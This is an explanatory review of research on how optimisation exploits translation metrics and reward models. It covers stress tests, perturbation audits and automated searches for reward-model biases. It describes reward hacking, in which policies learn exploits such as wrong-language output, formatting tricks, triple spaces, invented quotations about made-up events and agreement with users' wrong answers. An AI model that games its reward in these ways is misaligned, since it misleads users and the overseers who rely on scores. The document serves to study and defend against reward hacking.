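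Liu and colleagues illustrate other failures with a sentence about gymnastics that the model should have translated from English into Chinese. MetricX scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). A Korean translation scored −2.36, an English paraphrase scored −3.08, and a Chinese version with an invented clause about athletes training without worrying about safety scored −2.05. The example includes no correct translation, so it shows that MetricX barely penalises these errors but not whether it prefers them to a correct one. A policy could still learn to make them, because it loses little by doing so and may gain if the faulty text is easier to produce.

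The team's repairs created new problems. They added a score for word alignment, which penalises missing and extra words, but a policy could still do well on both scores with text in the wrong language, so they gave any such text the minimum reward. The alignment score also favoured words copied from the source, which could lead to sentences that mixed languages. The language detector alone struggled to recognise these, so the team added a detector for mixed text. A developer who repairs a metric should therefore repeat the stress test on the new version.

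This is good evidence that current quality-estimation metrics have large exploits. It is weaker evidence about the same metrics when they are given a reference translation, since a copied source sentence would look very different from the reference.

The length of a test also matters. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) uses the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO to train policies to write source texts that are hard to translate. One policy was trained against Sentinel, a metric that estimates translation quality from the source text alone. It achieved the lowest Sentinel score of any policy, but its texts were slightly easier to translate than the originals when measured by COMET. The paper also compares a policy at step 2,000 with a collapsed version at step 3,500 that relied on a narrow set of constructions, a failure that a test ending at step 2,000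 would have missed.

### Selecting outputs with a metric

A developer can also stress a metric without training a policy, by using the metric to select among a model's outputs. Best-of-n does this with metrics that need no reference. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding extends the idea to metrics that do need one, by using the model's own samples as stand-in references. In the notation of Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, it chooses

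h* = argmax_h (1/|Y|) Σ_y u(h, y),

where h is a candidate, Y is the set of stand-in references, and u(h, y) is the metric's score for h when y is the reference. The winner is the candidate that resembles the other samples most closely, as the metric measures resemblance. If nine of ten samples say "Tuesday" and one says "Thursday", the odd one will usually lose. If most of the samples share a mistake, the mistake will usually win.

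Soetedjo and colleagues selected among 256 candidate translations from English to German. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 8.0 points and lowered BLEU by 0.5, while selecting with BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 points and lowered BLEU by 1.4. Each of the five metrics used for selection was highest for the translations selected with it. But selecting with COMET also raised several other scores, so a lopsided gain does not prove that the translations got worse. The paper argues, plausibly, that larger pools give MBR decoding more chances to exploit a metric, but its experiments varied only the number of stand-in references, not the number of candidates. Adding references generally improved the scores, including those of metrics not used for selection.

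Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied a problem they call metric interference, which arises when developers evaluate a system with a metric that has already influenced its outputs, or with a related metric. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, they compared MBR decoding with 20 candidates per sentence to greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next word. In English-to-Chinese translation, selecting with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

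COMET and chrF still moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences. In most of the other cases, about a third of all sentences, COMET rose and chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. An average over the whole test set hides this pattern, so evaluators running a stress test should compare the scores sentence by sentence and read the cases that diverge most.

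LLM judges had the same problem. The team selected Chinese–English translations with Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge. The average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Selecting with a second judge, InstructScore, produced a similar result. Each judge also rated the other's selections slightly above the greedy translations, so a developer who used one judge for selection and the other for evaluation would have reported an improvement even though COMET and chrF fell. Prometheus 2 is small by current standards, and the effect may differ in size for stronger judges.

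### What human raters found

The best evidence comes from people, because a disagreement between metrics doesn't show which is right. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generated 128 candidates per sentence with Gemini 1.0 Pro and asked professional-style error annotators to mark the mistakes in the translations selected from them. The study covered six language pairs, with 400 source segments for each.

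Selecting translations with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language pair, human raters found the selected translations significantly worse, although other neural metrics had scored them significantly better. The raters also marked more errors overall in translations selected with MetricX-QE, a quality-estimation metric. Six other neural metrics, from both the MetricX and COMET families, still scored those translations higher than the greedy ones, so agreement among several metrics does not guarantee that people will see an improvement.

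One example comes from a Chinese story about an online purchase. The buyer calls to ask whether an item has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Selecting translations with MetricX or xCOMET produced a fluent English sentence in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave this sentence ten penalty points for accuracy, but its xCOMET score was perfect.

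Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR translations to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the gains came mostly from better fluency and style, and that modern language models have little room to improve on either. If so, a metric that was safe to optimise for an older model may not be safe for a newer one. However, each translation had only one rater, and all the translations came from one language model.

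Selecting with a combination of metrics worked better. The best combination, which averaged each candidate's rank over many metrics, significantly outperformed greedy decoding in the human ratings. Kovacs and colleagues think the metrics' different errors partly cancelled out. In the shipping example, two other metrics scored the false sentence lower, which helped the combinations avoid it.

### Evidence from the WMT competitions

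The WMT competition tests metrics under more realistic conditions, because entrants have a reason to raise their scores. In the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the organisers averaged five automatic scores, three from trained metrics and two from LLM judges. They warned that some entrants had optimised their systems for these metrics. The organisers had included the LLM judges partly as a safeguard, but some entrants had also used the judges' scoring method as a reward.

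*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the human evaluation, winning in 14 language pairs.

The automatic scores already showed a sign of a problem. The table compares the two systems on English-to-Egyptian Arabic translation. Higher is better for every score, including the negative ones.

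| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, but both judges scored Gemini higher. The average weighted every score equally and included more trained metrics than judges, so Shy-hunyuan-MT came out ahead.

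We would expect this from a system tuned on trained metrics, but the rankings alone can't establish the cause, because metrics also misjudge systems that nobody has tuned on them. A proper test would have people rate the same system before and after tuning. Human raters placed Shy-hunyuan-MT, which has 7 billion parameters, joint first among the smaller, open systems in ten language pairs. Its metrics overrated a good system, which is harder to notice than a system collapsing into hotel reviews.

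*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that three metrics not trained on human ratings, chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore, agreed best with human judgements of individual segments, outranking trained metrics that had done well in recent years. Interference might have contributed to this surprising result, since trained metrics should become less reliable on systems that developers have tuned with them. Lavie and colleagues say that the result needs further analysis.

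The 2025 human evaluation also had a selection problem. People rated only about 18 systems per language pair, and the organisers chose these largely by automatic score, so a good system with poor automatic scores might never have reached a human rater. WMT (2026) plans to have people rate every submitted system except obvious outliers. That should be a better test of metric-tuned systems, but the results are not yet out, and the conference is on 28 and 29 October 2026.

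### When the checking metrics share the flaw

A stress test depends on the metrics used for checking. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a flaw that all of these metrics share.

If two metrics share an error, selecting texts with one and checking them with the other can overstate the improvement. Suppose each metric's score is the sum of true quality, an error shared by both metrics and an error of its own. These parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 2, 1 and 1 respectively. If a developer selects texts with metric A until the average A score has risen by one point, the average score on metric B rises by (2 + 1)/4, or 0.75 points, while true quality rises by only 2/4, or 0.5. Checking with B therefore overestimates the improvement by 50%. Ten more metrics with the same shared error would not help, because their average would also rise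 by 0.75.

Many metrics are built on the same pretrained models. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, metrics that shared a pretrained model tended to move together, as COMET did with UniTE and BLEURT did with BERTScore. Lavie and colleagues list the models underlying the 2025 metrics. XLM-RoBERTa underlies COMET-22, most of YiSi-1 and their version of BERTScore, while MetricX-25 and at least three other entries use versions of Gemma 3. A developer who tested COMET-22 and used that version of BERTScore as an independent check would rely on the same pretrained model twice.

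Choosing metrics with different underlying models removes only part of the problem. Many trained metrics learn from the same WMT ratings, and their developers compare them using the same WMT procedure. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) found that this procedure favours metrics that put more weight on preserving meaning than on fluency, and that this bias carries over into metric development. Metrics built on different models may therefore all undervalue fluency.

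At least one of the checking metrics should use no pretrained model at all. chrF takes little compute and cannot share a neural metric's blind spots, but it penalises legitimate paraphrases, so a fall in chrF is a reason to read the texts rather than proof of an exploit. Pombal and colleagues combine metrics more formally. Using systems that a metric has not influenced, they train a model to predict that metric's score from the scores of many others. They then use the predicted score for systems that the metric has influenced. On WMT's 2024 data, this ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs. The method will still fail if the other metrics share the error, so a developer who needs to be sure has to collect human judgments.

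### How strong must the test be?

A stress test can prove that a metric is exploitable, but a test that finds no exploit is much harder to interpret, because the real training run may be longer, use a larger model, or start from a policy that writes different kinds of text.

A short test may also never sample a rare exploit. A tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that appears in one text in 10,000. Beam search makes this problem more likely because it returns only highly probable texts, so a rare exploit may never be among the 12 candidates.

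Varying the optimisation runs may matter as much as optimising harder. Tests in half of Yan and colleagues' language directions would have missed BLEURT's weakness, and longer training in those directions might not have exposed it. Testers can vary the starting model, its training data, the language, how the model samples candidates and the optimisation algorithm, but no published result shows which of these changes uncovers the most exploits for a given amount of computing.

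Researchers could measure this by training several full-sized policies against a set of metrics, some with planted biases, and having people identify the exploits each policy learned. Separate teams, unaware of the planted biases, would run smaller tests on the same metrics. Some teams would use all their compute on one long run, and others would divide it among ten short runs with different starting models. Researchers would score each test by the share of the full-sized policies' exploits it found and the number of harmless differences it reported as exploits.

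Developers could afford to test every new version of a metric if many short runs found most of the exploits at a few per cent of the cost of a full run. If finding them took a run of nearly full length, a separate stress test would save little, and developers should instead spend the money on monitoring the real training run and having people rate its outputs.

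## How can a metric be audited on text unlike its training data?

A stress test can miss an exploit that the optimiser never samples. If testers suspect a weakness, they can write text that targets it themselves and see how the metric scores it. In a perturbation test, they change one property of a text while keeping its meaning the same, then measure how much the score changes. Such tests can cover text that the metric's training data lacks, and they complement automated searches for unknown weaknesses.

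If a summary reads "The council will close the Mill Street bridge on 3 May for six weeks of repairs," replacing "close" with "shut" should barely change its score, while replacing "3 May" with "3 June" should lower it. An audit needs both kinds of edit, because a metric that gave every text the same score would pass every test of the first kind.

Most recent audits test reward models with meaning-preserving edits. They start from a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a better response y_w and a worse response y_l. The margin is R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l), where R is the reward model's score. Testers edit the prompt or the responses, score the pair again and compare the two margins.

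### Editing both responses

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 edits to pairs from the original RewardBench. Some edits follow templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate natural variation, with paraphrases, typing errors, or text converted to speech and back. The rest are domain-specific, such as renaming the variables in a program.

Most of the edits change both responses in the same way. Putting a response inside ten pairs of quotation marks preserves its meaning but makes it uglier, so a lower score could be fair. But if both responses get the quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher. Wu and colleagues therefore measured changes in ranking accuracy rather than in raw scores.

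All ten leading reward models in the test lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. One edit also exposed a flaw in the benchmark. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect response always puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model can therefore choose correctly without checking the mathematics. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. The ranking also changed. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

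### Measuring the margin

Accuracy changes only when an edit reverses a pair. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, look for smaller losses. They convert each margin into a confidence,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)),

which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the better response pulls ahead. The loss for each pair is its confidence before the edit minus its confidence after it. The table shows five pairs with invented margins.

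| Pair | Margin before | Margin after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The reward model ranks four of the five pairs correctly before and after the edit, so its accuracy stays at 80%. But its confidence falls on every pair, by 0.15 on average. Pair 4 is now close to reversing, and a policy trained on these scores would get a weaker signal in favour of the better responses.

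To check whether such a loss is due to chance, Zang and colleagues use a paired permutation test. If the edit did no systematic harm, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. In each of B rounds, the test flips the signs of the differences at random and recomputes the t-statistic (the mean difference divided by its standard error). If c of the results are at least as large as the original t-statistic, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The five pairs allow 32 combinations of signs, and only the original one gives a t-statistic this large, so the exact p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. The test doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, and in this audit they often weren't.

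With enough pairs, even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant. The audit therefore also reports an effect size, the mean loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. A reward model fails if the p-value is below the chosen threshold and the effect size is above a tolerance that the user sets. The effect size in the example is 2.5, which is unrealistically large because all five losses are similar. In the real audit, the significant effects on chat responses ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9.

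Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten edits, five that add noise to the prompt and five that restyle the responses. The table shows how many reward models had a significant loss of confidence on chat pairs, before any tolerance is applied.

| Edit | Part edited | Reward models affected (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks for emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
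| Irrelevant username | Prompt | 12 |
| Irrelevant web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Longer version | Responses | 4 |
| Structured formatting | Responses | 9 |
| Synonyms | Responses | 20 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 |
| Translation, expansion and formatting | Responses | 11 |

Restyling the responses caused 66 of the 107 significant losses. Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 reward models failed on both kinds of edit, but in their chat results only 15 had significant losses on both kinds, and 22 had a significant loss on at least one edit. Failures were much rarer in mathematics and code. Translation combined with expansion and formatting affected only half as many reward models as translation alone, so the effects of separate edits are not additive.

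The method needs continuous scores. It is less suited to an LLM judge that only names a winner, as Zang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Editing one response

Editing both responses in the same way can hide a serious flaw in the metric. Suppose a metric adds one point for bold text. If testers add bold text to both responses, both scores rise by a point and the margin stays the same. The metric passes, but a policy could gain a point per response by using bold. The swap of answer formats avoided this problem because it changed the two responses differently.

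Testers can instead find out whether a metric rewards a feature by comparing a response with an edited copy. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected responses that contained a formatting pattern and removed only that pattern, making 200 pairs per pattern. A metric with no preference would choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, chose it 89.5% of the time for bold text and 86.75% for emojis. One reward model retrained to remove several other biases chose the version with lists 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the model it was based on.

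A list can make the same content easier to read, so half is not always the right standard. Zhang and colleagues examined a dataset of 50,000 human comparisons and found lists in 39% of the preferred responses and 32% of the others. This gap is much smaller than GPT-4's, but it could reflect a real benefit.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided part of this problem by using questions with known answers. They tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. To test for length bias, they took school mathematics problems and compared an incorrect answer with a short correct answer and a long one, which averaged 171 and 477 words. The older model did better when the correct answer was long. Several of the newer models did worse, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had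 tried to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. An audit that looked only for a preference for longer text would have missed this.

The other biases also persisted. When correct answers began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. *HARVE* (2026) reports a related weakness, using a benchmark that pairs good responses with versions that use known exploits. When the exploit was to delete expressions of uncertainty, one reward model chose the good response only 21% of the time. Fein and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, using only questions that the reward model could answer without a suggestion. The five models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

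The team then tried to remove each bias from inside the reward model. A reward model represents a text as a vector h before turning it into a score. The average vector for long answers minus the average for short ones gives a direction, p, which they scale to length one. They then replace h with

h − (p·h)p,

so that the position of a text along this direction no longer affects its score. This reduced the biases about length and uncertainty in all five models, and the bias about the order of answers in three. Fein and colleagues call these biases simple.

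They call a bias complex if removing one direction doesn't work. They could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm. They also class a preference for the writing styles of particular language models as complex, though the correlation between reward and style was only about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 at its highest for individual models. The label depends on only one kind of repair, so a more sophisticated one might still remove a complex bias.

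Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Zang and colleagues audited, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time but showed significant losses on six of the ten edits.

### Does the rewriting preserve quality?

A perturbation test counts any change in score as the metric's error, even when the rewriting has changed the content. This kind of change occurs in two of the examples that Zang and colleagues print. One response correctly gives the 23rd day of a month that starts on a Monday as a Tuesday, but the longer version makes an arithmetic mistake and answers Wednesday. Another response calls a Danish pork dish "roast beef", and the version with synonyms corrects this to pork. A good metric should score the two versions of each response differently.

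A perfect metric can fail the audit if rewriting reverses which response is better in a few pairs. Suppose a metric has a confidence of 0.95 in the better response in each of 100 pairs, and rewriting makes that response the worse one in five pairs. The metric should reverse its preference in those five, so its confidence in the originally better response falls to 0.05 there and stays the same elsewhere. The effect size is then 0.23 and the p-value about 0.03. Many of the significant losses in the real audit were about this size.

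This could explain part of the difference between prompt noise and restyled responses. Adding a username to a prompt can hardly change which response is better, but having a language model rewrite whole responses can. Translation is a doubtful test for another reason. Someone who asks a question in English and gets two answers in Chinese may find both useless, so a smaller margin could be correct.

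Wu and colleagues admit that some of their edits may not preserve meaning. For three of them, they required a similarity of at least 0.7 between the vectors representing the original and edited texts. Such a filter might let through a change from Tuesday to Wednesday. Testers could use a program to check final answers in mathematics. For other text, people should compare a sample of originals and rewrites without knowing which is which, and an audit should report how often they found a difference in quality.

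### Does failing an audit predict reward hacking?

The most direct evidence comes from planting a bias in the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on about 71,600 preference pairs, with all examples of the tested pattern removed. They then added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had the pattern. Adding about 500 pairs, or 0.7% more data, raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88% and for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

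Next, they trained policies with a reward model that had both biases. They compared PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with two forms of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on ranked pairs of its own responses. The offline form collects all the responses before training, while the iterative form collects new ones from the updated policy after each round. The policies trained with PPO and iterative DPO used bold text and lists more than the one trained offline. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy was about as biased as the offline policy after 60,000. Repeated sampling from the updated policy therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. They report that best-of-n selection also exploited the biases.

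This shows that a policy can learn a preference found by editing text without anyone deliberately training it to do so. The main measure was how often the patterns appeared, so the result doesn't establish how much quality fell. Bold text and lists are also easy for a policy to find, since the original model already used both.

Zang and colleagues tested the audit's predictions on ten reward models, five with low effect sizes and five with high ones. They used each model to train two policies, one normally and one with noisy prompts and instructions that pushed its responses towards the edited styles. GPT-5 compared the two policies' responses. The higher a reward model's effect size, the worse its second policy did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. For the change in accuracy, the correlation was only −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models.

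This supports measuring the margin, but the experiment forced the policies into the styles that the audit had tested. It shows that a weakness does harm once a policy reaches it, but not whether an ordinary policy would reach it without being forced. Choosing reward models from the two extremes also tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26.

Fein and colleagues' results on length suggest that a bias that is clear in edited text can matter little in practice. With 64 natural candidates for each mathematics problem, the correlation between reward and length was only about 0.08 in absolute value. Removing the bias cut this to below 0.01, but raised the accuracy of the selected answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The candidates probably varied less in length than the edited answers, so the bias had little effect on which answers were selected. Reinforcement learning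 could still push a policy towards lengths that the original model rarely produces.

Wu and colleagues made a reward model more robust by adding a training penalty whenever a response and its paraphrase got different scores. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on edited chat pairs, from 15.3 to 7.9 points, although the training had used only paraphrases. When this model and an ordinary one each selected a response from 64 candidates, an LLM judge preferred the robust model's choice up to 59% of the time. Some of that gain may have come from training on more text, because this comparison didn't include a model trained on the paraphrases without the penalty.

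A better test would audit a varied set of reward models, train policies against them without steering, and check whether the features that failed the audit are the ones that spread. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) has a suitable design for models that score reasoning steps. It trains a policy on competition mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning and tracks the policy's reward alongside its share of correct answers.

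### How much text does an audit cover?

The number of edits in an audit is a poor measure of its coverage. Several of Zang and colleagues' prompt edits closely resemble ones that Wu and colleagues had used, so passing both audits is less reassuring than passing 38 separate tests. Results also depend on the starting texts. The same ten edits exposed more failures in chat pairs from RewardBench than in those from RM-Bench, the benchmark used for the main audit. Passing one kind of test is also a weak predictor of passing another. On chat pairs, the correlation between a reward model's weakness to prompt noise and its weakness to restyled responses was only 0.47.

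Coverage also depends on how far the policy will move from the original model. With a KL budget of 7 nats, any feature found in at least one in about 1,100 of the original model's responses could come to appear in all of the policy's responses. Nobody can list all of these features, because any combination of wording, content and layout counts as one.

After optimisation, developers could estimate how much an audit had missed. They would multiply the increase in each tested feature by the points it earns, add up the results, and compare the total with how much more the proxy score rose than the reference score. If tested features explained 0.6 points of a 2-point gap, the audit would have covered 30% of the reward hacking in that run. This assumes that the features' effects can be added together, which the results for combined edits give some reason to doubt.

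Before training, it is harder to estimate how many of a metric's weaknesses remain undiscovered. One option, adapted from a method ecologists use to count animals, is to have two teams list the weaknesses independently. If one team finds 12, the other finds 10 and they have 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams read the same papers and test the same familiar biases, or if some weaknesses are much harder to find than others. For example, both teams would probably miss a German hotel review that scores well as a translation of any source text. Researchers could measure this error by planting biases of varying obscurity in a metric and comparing the estimated number of missed weaknesses with the number of planted biases that both teams missed.

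## Can unknown weaknesses of a metric be found automatically?

An audit with prepared edits covers only the weaknesses that testers already suspect. Automated searches are meant to find unsuspected weaknesses before developers train a policy on the metric. Some searches return descriptions, such as "the response invents a quotation", while others return individual texts that the metric scores wrongly. A description covers many texts and suggests how to fix the metric, but a search for individual texts can find failures that nobody has described.

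A search can try all of the shortest possible responses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses a method that scores every token (a word or part of a word) in a language model's vocabulary as a complete response. Very short responses are worth testing because some LLM judges give credit to answers that are almost empty. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token responses, so a search of longer responses has to be selective.

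### Searching for biases in words

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, look for features that a reward model rewards but a stronger judge dislikes. For a feature A, such as triple spaces between words, they compare a response that has the feature with a nearly identical one that lacks it. The strength of the bias is the average difference in reward,

R(A) = E[R(x, y_with) − R(x, y_without)],

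and J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature. The feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the judge, in place of people.

The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B (in full, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B), which Zang and colleagues also audited. Wang and colleagues searched 20 topics separately because a reward model may favour a feature only for some kinds of prompt. Adding a list raised the score by only 0.02 points on a broad mix of prompts, but by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides.

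For each topic, six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and lists features that separate high scores from low ones. The team reverses the scores shown to this language model, so the answers that the reward model scored highest appear to have scored lowest. This steers the language model towards features that look undesirable. The instructions don't mention reward-model biases, because that might prompt the language model to list familiar ones.

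A rewriting model adds each proposed feature to existing responses with as few other changes as possible, and the reward model and the judge compare the versions. The search keeps about 16 features that get high reward but low approval from the judge. A language model writes four variations of each, and the cycle repeats. The team then tests the remaining features on new prompts with rewriting models from three companies, and manually removes duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind.

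This left 17 candidates, from seven of the 20 topics. On another set of unseen prompts, ten of them had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge. The table shows six of these ten, with ranges across the three rewriting models. The last column shows how often each feature already appeared in the sampled responses.

| Feature | Topic | Change in reward | Judge prefers it | Already present |
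|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% | 0.0% |
| Opening claim to be unbiased | Political opinions | +1.2 to +1.3 | 36–41% | 0.4% |
| Uncited quotation from an official | Made-up events | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% | 1.6% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% | 6.0% |
| Claim to learn from conversations | AI consciousness | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11–12% | 10.2% |
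| Praise for staying vigilant | Conspiracy theories | +0.2 to +1.1 | 9–36% | 33.1% |

The search found the triple spaces indirectly. One sampled response contained a typing error, which led to the candidate "contains typing errors". Typing errors lowered the reward by 0.40, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The variation after that, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91. The search got that far because each round discards at most 40% of the candidates for low reward, so a few unpromising ones survive.

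The effect of triple spaces also depends heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised the scores of responses about conspiracy theories by 2.37 points and lowered the scores of workplace emails by 3.68. The average effect over all 20 topics is 0.07 points, so an audit that pooled the topics would have found almost no effect. A policy could still exploit the flaw by using extra spaces only on topics where they raise the score.

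The invented quotations suggested a broader weakness, so the team wrote and tested their own description of it. Adding specific but false details about a made-up event raised the reward by 2.52 points, although the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time. Policies trained on such a reward model may learn to write convincingly about events that never happened.

Some of the other biases are more doubtful. Suggesting professional help to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory is arguably good advice, even if the judge dislikes it. Several of the original responses printed in the paper are also bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." The rewriting models had instructions to keep the length about the same, but adding any sentence to such a short refusal at least doubles its length. The reward model may therefore have rewarded the fuller response rather than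 the particular advice.

The search can also overfit to the model that does its rewriting. It used only GPT-5 mini for rewriting until the final checks. Four of the 17 candidates had no significant effect on the reward model in the last test, and all four had their largest effect with GPT-5 mini. In one case, replacing short bullet points with long ones added 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, but only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two models. Without those other models, the team might have reported an effect of GPT-5 mini's rewriting as a bias of Skywork.

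### Does repeated refinement help?

Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 candidates. The flat search proposed all of them at once. Another started with 64 and refined the best in two rounds, with eight variations of each, and the deepest used four rounds with four variations. They scored each search by

Σ R(A_i) · (1 − max_{j<i} s_ij),

where the sum runs over the biases found, from strongest to weakest, and s_ij is the similarity between two descriptions. Suppose a search finds biases with strengths 2.0 and 1.5. If their similarity is 0.8, the total is 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3, but if it is 0.2, the total is 3.2. The formula prevents a search from scoring well by describing one bias in many ways.

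The deepest search did best, and the flat search did worst. But the team ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any biases that passed the checks. They say firm conclusions would need more runs. The triple spaces are a better argument for refinement, because none of the sampled responses had them and the search found them only through variations.

### Recall on planted biases

A search should also find most of the biases that exist. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting biases toward responses that open with a word like "Sure", responses with section headings, and responses with lists. They used the same reward model to produce both a reward score and a judge score. When a response had the favored feature, they added b points to its reward score and subtracted b points from its judge score. They also added random noise to both scores to simulate everything else that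 affects them.

The test covered only the first step, in which a language model proposes features. The model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than b. However, Wang and colleagues note that the model may not be relying only on the scores. It may propose headings and lists whenever they appear. If so, recall on less familiar features could be much lower.

Recall depended more on how often the feature appeared in the responses. It was highest when the feature was moderately common and fell when it was rare or nearly universal. The estimates are rough because each setting had only ten trials. Five successes would be compatible with a true recall from 24% to 76%, and even ten would be compatible with a true recall as low as 72%.

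Wang and colleagues conclude that their search didn't find every bias, but that it probably didn't miss any obvious and pervasive ones. The results support no stronger conclusion, because all three planted biases were obvious and the experiment didn't test whether later refinement recovers rare ones.

### Testing an explanation in both directions

Wang and colleagues mostly test a feature by adding it to a response and comparing the result with the original. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tests features by removing them. It starts from two responses to the same prompt, one of which the reward model scored higher. A small language model proposes features that might explain the difference in score. A rewriting model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passes only if adding it raises the score and removing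 it lowers the score.

One of their examples is the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One response worked through several steps and gave 24, while the other gave only the answer 4. Both were wrong, but the reward model scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. The explainer's hypothesis was that step-by-step working raised the score. Adding steps to the lower-scoring response raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the other lowered its score by 3.6.

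The explainer is first trained to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of responses. It then proposes explanations for 4,000 more pairs, and a round of DPO makes it more likely to produce the kinds that passed these tests. On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, 38–48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed in both directions, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o. Most proposals still failed, so developers should test each one before believing it.

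Passing isn't strong evidence on its own either, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. Suppose an irrelevant edit raises the score with probability p and lowers it otherwise. It passes both tests with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The rate could be higher in practice, because the higher-scoring response may owe part of its score to lucky wording that almost any edit would disturb. Running the same test with random edits would show how many explanations pass by luck.

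He and colleagues looked for biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B using 50 pairs of responses. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with human preferences about that pair. GPT-5.5 grouped the remaining explanations into six biases: padding, prestigious language, repeating the user's details, drifting into related topics, assertive wording, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

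These are weaker evidence of discovery than the triple spaces because the instructions for writing the initial explanations already listed unnecessary length, redundancy, prestigious language and confidence as possible shortcuts. About a fifth of the training examples also came from collections of known reward-hacking patterns. The method may be good at recognising which familiar biases a reward model has, but it hasn't yet been shown to find unfamiliar ones.

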